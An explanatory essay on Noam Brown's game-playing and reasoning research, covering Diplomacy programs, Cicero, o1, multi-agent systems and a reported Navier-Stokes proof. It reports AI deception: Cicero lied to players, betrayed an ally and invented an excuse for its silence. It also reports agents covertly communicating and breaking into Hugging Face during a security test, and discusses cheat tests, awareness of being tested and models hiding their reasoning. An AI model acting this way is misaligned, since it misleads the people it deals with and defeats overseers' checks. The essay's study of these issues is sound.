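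The team began with no-press Diplomacy, a version of the game that bans conversation. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), Jonathan Gray, Lerer, Anton Bakhtin and Brown added search to a model trained to imitate people, and their program ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular website. A year later, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, David Wu, Lerer and Brown trained a program through self-play, without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game it settled on a style incompatible with that of programs trained on human games.

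The program had learned its own conventions, so a person who does not recognize its signal for an alliance may mistake a friendly move for an attack. Training against a fixed imitation of human players is not enough either. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that a program may discover strange moves that make the imitation respond well but confuse real people.

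The team's answer was piKL, a search method that balances how good a move is against how likely a person would be to play it. It gives each move a probability proportional to

(human probability of the move) × exp(value of the move / λ).

The number λ sets how closely the program sticks to human habits. Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the search values the familiar move at 1 and the unusual one at 2. The program then plays the familiar move 89% of the time with λ at 10, 77% with λ at 1, and 6% with λ at 0.2.

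At some settings, piKL played better than plain imitation and predicted human moves at least as well, probably because good players plan ahead in ways that imitation alone does not capture. In Hanabi, where the top score is 25, Hu and colleagues' model that imitated human players averaged 19.72 when paired with itself, while models trained with piKL averaged between 21.81 and 22.66. Their finished program also did better than human experts when each was paired with unfamiliar human players of mixed ability.

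Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then combined piKL with self-play for a version of Diplomacy without conversation. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, their two programs had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

### One turn of Cicero

Cicero added conversation. The team described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in November 2022. When playing France, for example, Cicero might want England's help to take Belgium.

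Cicero first predicts every player's orders from the board and the messages so far. If England has just offered support, Cicero considers that support more likely. It then uses piKL to compare its own possible orders against those predictions, and decides to move into Belgium. For its conversation with England, it pairs this plan with orders England might agree to, such as supporting the move.

A language model then writes possible messages that fit the pair of plans, such as a request for support into Belgium. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, do not match the plan or would harm Cicero's position, for instance by revealing an attack to its target. Each reply from England can change Cicero's predictions and therefore its plan. When the time for negotiation runs out, Cicero submits its orders.

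The language model was small even for 2022, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown recalled that Cicero occasionally denied having sent a message that was still visible in the chat, and accused the other player of lying. People assumed they were playing someone who was tired, drunk or joking. The team worried that if one player discovered Cicero was a bot, every player would start looking for one.

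Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8% of the points in a game, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. This comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because any points it wins lower the average for the other six players. An even split would give each player 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

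Cicero also ranked in the top 10% of league participants who had played more than one game. Its opponents did not know they were playing a machine. Latent Space's host described the result more broadly, as the top 10% of all human players.

### Was Cicero honest?

The team described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to, mainly because it was designed to base its messages on the moves it planned at the time of writing. Those plans could change afterwards, however, and nothing in the design made Cicero keep a promise from an earlier turn.

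In *AI Deception* (2023), Peter Park and colleagues rejected the team's description. In one game they cite, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded that sea, and told Germany that England had been fooled. In another game, a technical failure left Cicero silent for ten minutes, and it later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

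The two sides were partly judging different things. The team's safeguard linked each message to the orders under discussion, but the promise to England was about what France would do if something else happened later. A program can pass that check and still mislead someone over the course of a conversation. Park and colleagues' examples do not establish how often Cicero deceived people, but they show that the safeguard failed to prevent serious deception.

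In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues examined whether talking helped Cicero win. They ran two dozen new games between people and Cicero, totaling over 200 player-hours. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans, but mainly through tactics, and it was poor at persuasion and deception. These results weaken the case for Cicero as a human-level negotiator. They do not rebut Park and colleagues' claim that Cicero lied, since it could lie without persuading anyone.

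Brown told Latent Space that many AI safety researchers, none of whom he named, had liked Cicero because it was easy to steer. Its explicit plans let people see what it was trying to do, and several researchers told him that this could be a good route to safer systems. An inspectable plan would help someone catch a deceptive message only if they checked the message against the plan.

Brown had started playing Diplomacy seriously to help him tell Cicero's mistakes from its good ideas. He kept playing after the project ended and won the World Diplomacy Championship in 2025. He did not use Cicero during the tournament, but said watching it play had helped him.

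### Who did the work

Brown's own contribution is best documented for Pluribus. He and Sandholm designed the algorithms and experiments and wrote the paper together, and Brown wrote the code. They also disclosed that most of the code in Pluribus was earlier work from Sandholm's laboratory. The ReBeL paper lists Brown and Bakhtin first, as equal contributors, followed by Lerer and Qucheng Gong.

The later projects had many authors in common, according to the bibliography dblp. Lerer worked with Brown on poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy, and was first author of the 2019 Hanabi paper. Bakhtin was first author of two of the three papers on Diplomacy without conversation, and Gray was first author of the third. Athul Paul Jacob was first author of the piKL paper, with Wu second and Gabriele Farina third. Farina had already written about faster equilibrium methods with Brown and Sandholm at Carnegie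 Mellon.

Brown is the last author of all four of these Diplomacy and piKL papers. In computer science, the senior researcher on a project is often listed last, which suggests that Brown guided the work while others did much of the building. The Cicero paper lists its more than two dozen authors alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate their roles. Its authors include Emily Dinan and Mike Lewis, language researchers who worked on the dialogue. On his website, Brown credits Cicero to "my teammates and I".

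## Reasoning research at OpenAI, known from company credits and interviews

OpenAI has not published the full methods behind its reasoning models, so public sources are clearer about what the models can do than about which parts Brown built.

### A disagreement with Ilya Sutskever

In late 2021, while Brown was still at Facebook, OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever asked him over a meal when he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Brown told Latent Space he had answered that it was still far off, because language models could handle almost any subject but had no equally general way to reason. He thought companies would run out of money for larger models before size alone produced superintelligence, and he saw finding a general way to reason as a huge open question. Sutskever agreed that something was missing but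 thought it might not be that hard to find.

Brown now says he was wrong about the difficulty. He did not know then, before he joined OpenAI, that Sutskever and others there were already working on the problem with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A Latent Space host mentioned a rumored code name, GPT-Zero, and asked why the attempt had not worked. Brown replied that in many ways it had worked, and that the later research built on it. After joining OpenAI, he read Sutskever's internal documents from 2021 and 2022 and was impressed by how clearly they set out what was needed.

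The results improved gradually, and around October or November 2023 Brown became convinced they were conclusive. His colleagues still disagreed about what they had found. Many valued it mainly as a way to learn more from limited data, because they expected to run out of training text before computing power. Brown thought it was also equivalent to an enormous increase in computing power.

They also argued about how much to invest. OpenAI was smaller then and short of computing power, so investing in reasoning took resources from other projects, which Brown recalls made some people unhappy. One researcher, who thought OpenAI was overestimating the idea, left for a competitor before o1 was released. The researcher later told Brown that the competitor had changed its whole research agenda after seeing o1. Brown does not name the researcher, and he told the story after the investment had succeeded.

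### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The company said in its announcement that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce a long chain of thought, or written working, before its final answer. In outline, the model attempts a problem, and training makes the kinds of working that led to success more likely. OpenAI said that this training taught o1 to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed.

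This differs from the search in Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm designed for poker. In o1, one network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so the method applies to any subject the model can write about. Developers had previously tried to get similar behavior by building systems that called an ordinary language model many times. Brown told Latent Space that such systems often made reasoning models perform worse.

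OpenAI also showed that accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Its charts used a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor, so steady gains required increasingly large amounts of additional computation. The scale had no numbers, so outsiders could not tell how much computation a given gain had required.

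On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, the older GPT-4o averaged 12%. The full o1 model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Two years later, an OpenAI model solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

The contributor list for o1 names Brown as one of about 20 "foundational contributors", listed alphabetically by first name. The group also includes Sutskever, Karl Cobbe, Hunter Lightman and Jason Wei. A separate leadership group includes Jakub Pachocki and Jerry Tworek but not Brown. 程 (2026) calls him the father of OpenAI's reasoning work in the title of a Chinese translation of his 2026 interview with Patel, *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*. The credits support the smaller claim that he was one of a group of early and important contributors.

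### How much thinking time is worth

Brown told Latent Space that in poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy, letting a program think before acting improved its play as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. The published poker results confirm that thinking helped a great deal, since subgame solving accounted for most of Libratus's lead over Baby Tartanian8.

However, that lead does not give a ratio of sizes. To measure the ratio, researchers would have to build larger and larger blueprints until one played as well without search as the small one did with it. They did not do this when testing Libratus, so the tests cannot confirm a figure of 1,000 or 100,000.

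Subgame solving for Libratus also used roughly 25 core-hours of computation per hand in the 2017 match. More computation can make a strategy worse if the method is wrong, as unsafe subgame solving did in one of the test games.

In March 2025 Brown said that some forms of reasoning AI could have appeared 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right algorithms. Three months later he told Latent Space that reasoning methods would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. The two statements are consistent if the first is about programs for games and the second is about language models.

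Pluribus shows why the first is plausible. Its blueprint took 12,400 core-hours to compute, so 1,000 processors running at a tenth of the speed would have needed about five days. Research centers had machines of that size in 2005, but they lacked the method.

A poker program also has the exact rules and can calculate where each action leads. A language model has to write every step of its reasoning itself, and if most of the steps are bad, writing more of them does not help. Brown compared such a model to a pigeon, which would not get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. He had not measured how capable a model must be before more reasoning helps, but he pointed out that people saw little benefit when they tried chain-of-thought methods on very small models.

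Extra thinking also helps with some questions much more than others. If a model has not learned when someone was born and cannot look it up, it can at best make an educated guess from what it has learned about the period.

### Beyond problems with easy answers

Reinforcement learning is simplest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Established researchers often asked Brown whether reasoning models could succeed elsewhere. He cited Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, as an example. No simple test identifies the best report, but people could tell good reports from bad ones and used the product heavily. Its popularity shows that reasoning models can be useful for such work, but not how much of the quality came from reasoning and how much from web access.

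In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score of 35 points out of 42. The model kept to the contestants' time limits, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, and three former medalists graded these for OpenAI, outside the official competition.

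Alexander Wei, who had co-authored the Cicero paper, led the small team behind the result. Sheryl Hsu and Brown were also on the team. Brown publicly credited Wei with pursuing an idea that few colleagues had believed in, so Brown's part in the result is best described as a contribution to Wei's project.

### Why self-play does not carry over simply

DeepMind's Go programs suggest that self-play is the obvious next step for language models. AlphaGo first learned from human games, as language models learn from text, and then gained strength from search, as reasoning models do from thinking. Self-play later took its successors far beyond any human player. Many people expect it to do the same for language models, but Brown sees two obstacles.

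One difficulty in applying self-play to mathematics is choosing the goal. In Go, self-play leads towards an unbeatable strategy, which is what a player wants, but mathematics has no opponent. Researchers could create an opponent by having one model set problems for another and rewarding the first when the second fails. Brown told Latent Space that the first model could then simply set problems like multiplying two 30-digit numbers. This is hard for a language model, but practicing it would not make the model better at mathematics.

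The other obstacle is the supply of suitable problems. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its training gets harder as it improves. A language model needs people or programs to supply its problems, and 程 quotes Brown as saying that it learns essentially nothing from one it can solve in a second. Progress could slow once researchers run out of hard enough problems. Brown does not think OpenAI has reached that point and expects there are ways around it.

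### Agents working in parallel

By June 2025 Brown was leading OpenAI's multi-agent team. He called the name misleading because the team also worked on getting a single model to think for hours or days instead of minutes.

Longer thinking slows research, and money alone does not solve this. If a model takes three weeks to answer, researchers need at least three weeks to test it, and they often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. Brown told Latent Space that this was probably the best argument for expecting AI to progress slowly. Users would not want to wait three years for an answer either. His remedy is to have several agents share the work, as companies form a team when one person would take too long. The agents can use the same amount of computation in less time, although each sees only part of the work.

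He also had a more speculative reason. Prehistoric people had much the same brains as people today but could not build a nuclear reactor. Brown attributes the difference to billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years, and he thinks large populations of AI agents could build up knowledge in a similar way. He gave no evidence for this in 2025 and declined to describe the team's methods.

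He said more in 2026, after OpenAI included a multi-agent option in GPT-5.6. In the usual design, a coordinating agent divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. These generally cannot talk to one another, even if one has already found what another needs. An agent that does not understand its instructions must either stop and ask or guess.

OpenAI's version has as little built-in structure as possible. An agent can send a message to any other agent at any time, and the text is added to what the recipient is reading. In one exchange Brown described, two agents reached different answers and questioned each other's reasoning. One then told the rest of the group that it had changed its mind. 小小 (2026) notes in *三个月后的AI有多猛，连顶尖研究员都不敢预测了* that the agents draw on some initial guidance from OpenAI about communicating and on what they have learned about organizations from human writing.

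Brown said that on some tests four agents finish in half the time that one needs. Each works for half as long, so the total cost doubles. Four agents that divided the work perfectly would finish in a quarter of the time at no extra cost. Sixteen agents show a similar pattern but are slightly less efficient. The benefit depends on the task. Searching the web divides up very well and mathematics fairly well, but Brown doubts that 10,000 agents would write a better novel than one.

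OpenAI trained its agents to cooperate closely. In a 2026 security evaluation, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and went on to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 小小, the team suspects the agents carried over the habit of cooperating from training. Most of Brown's colleagues lean towards caution about making agents so cooperative. He is not fully persuaded, because agents trained to oppose and deceive one another might be worse.

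### The Navier-Stokes problem

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) showed on 8 September that such a breakdown can happen. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

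About 10,000 agents, running an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. They produced 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Patel worked out that that much text would take one person 4,000 years of full-time thinking. The comparison is loose because many agents must have repeated each other's work or pursued ideas that failed.

Brown had not expected the result so soon. He had noticed that each year models could solve mathematics problems that took people about ten times longer, according to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己*, another Chinese account of the interview. The time a person would need rose from five seconds for a grade-school problem to about 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem. If the trend continued from 2025, models would solve problems that need about 1,700 hours of human work in 2028, when he thought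 a Millennium problem might be solved.

Although multi-agent systems are his own field, Brown gave them less than 10% of the credit. He said the success came mainly from a very capable general model that could work for a long time, and that large teams of agents attract attention because they are new and striking. The figure is his judgment, not a measurement. OpenAI's published tests stopped at about 16 agents, and nobody had tried the problem with only one.

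If every fourfold increase in agents continued to halve the time, as Brown's own numbers suggest, 10,000 agents would be about 100 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed roughly a year to solve the problem, instead of the four days it took OpenAI. On that assumption, the model was capable of solving the problem without the extra agents, but they made it much faster. Brown's low figure therefore makes sense for the agents' contribution to solving the problem at all, but understates their contribution to the speed.

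A dispute over credit accompanied the announcement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI to work on related problems for almost a year and made a breakthrough on 15 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it started work on 1 September after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved.

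Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that its model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked again whether it had trained on their sessions. This matters for Brown's explanation because a model that had learned from those drafts would deserve less of the credit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that some mathematicians were excited about what the result meant for their field, while others feared that AI would weaken human understanding.

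### Pace and safety

Brown expects AI to speed up AI research, but he does not think a hundredfold jump overnight is likely. Mathematics requires almost nothing but thought, whereas AI researchers have to train models and wait for results, often one experiment after another. He guessed that progress might become three times as fast, and 许 reports that he did not rule out a 50% or tenfold speedup. He is less confident that researchers can tell whether the resulting models are safe. In one test, they left the answer to a mathematics problem in a folder to see whether a model would cheat. The model treated the folder as a likely trap and did not open it. Brown thinks that when a test encourages models to cheat or scheme, the share that do so should be at or near zero, and that 1% is too high. But a low rate is reassuring only if the models would behave the same outside the test, and OpenAI's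 *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, also discusses models' awareness of being tested. Reading a model's chain of thought can help, although Brown warns that punishing a model for what it writes there may teach it to hide its intentions. He told Patel that he did not yet know how to ensure that each generation of models would be better behaved than the one that helped to build it.
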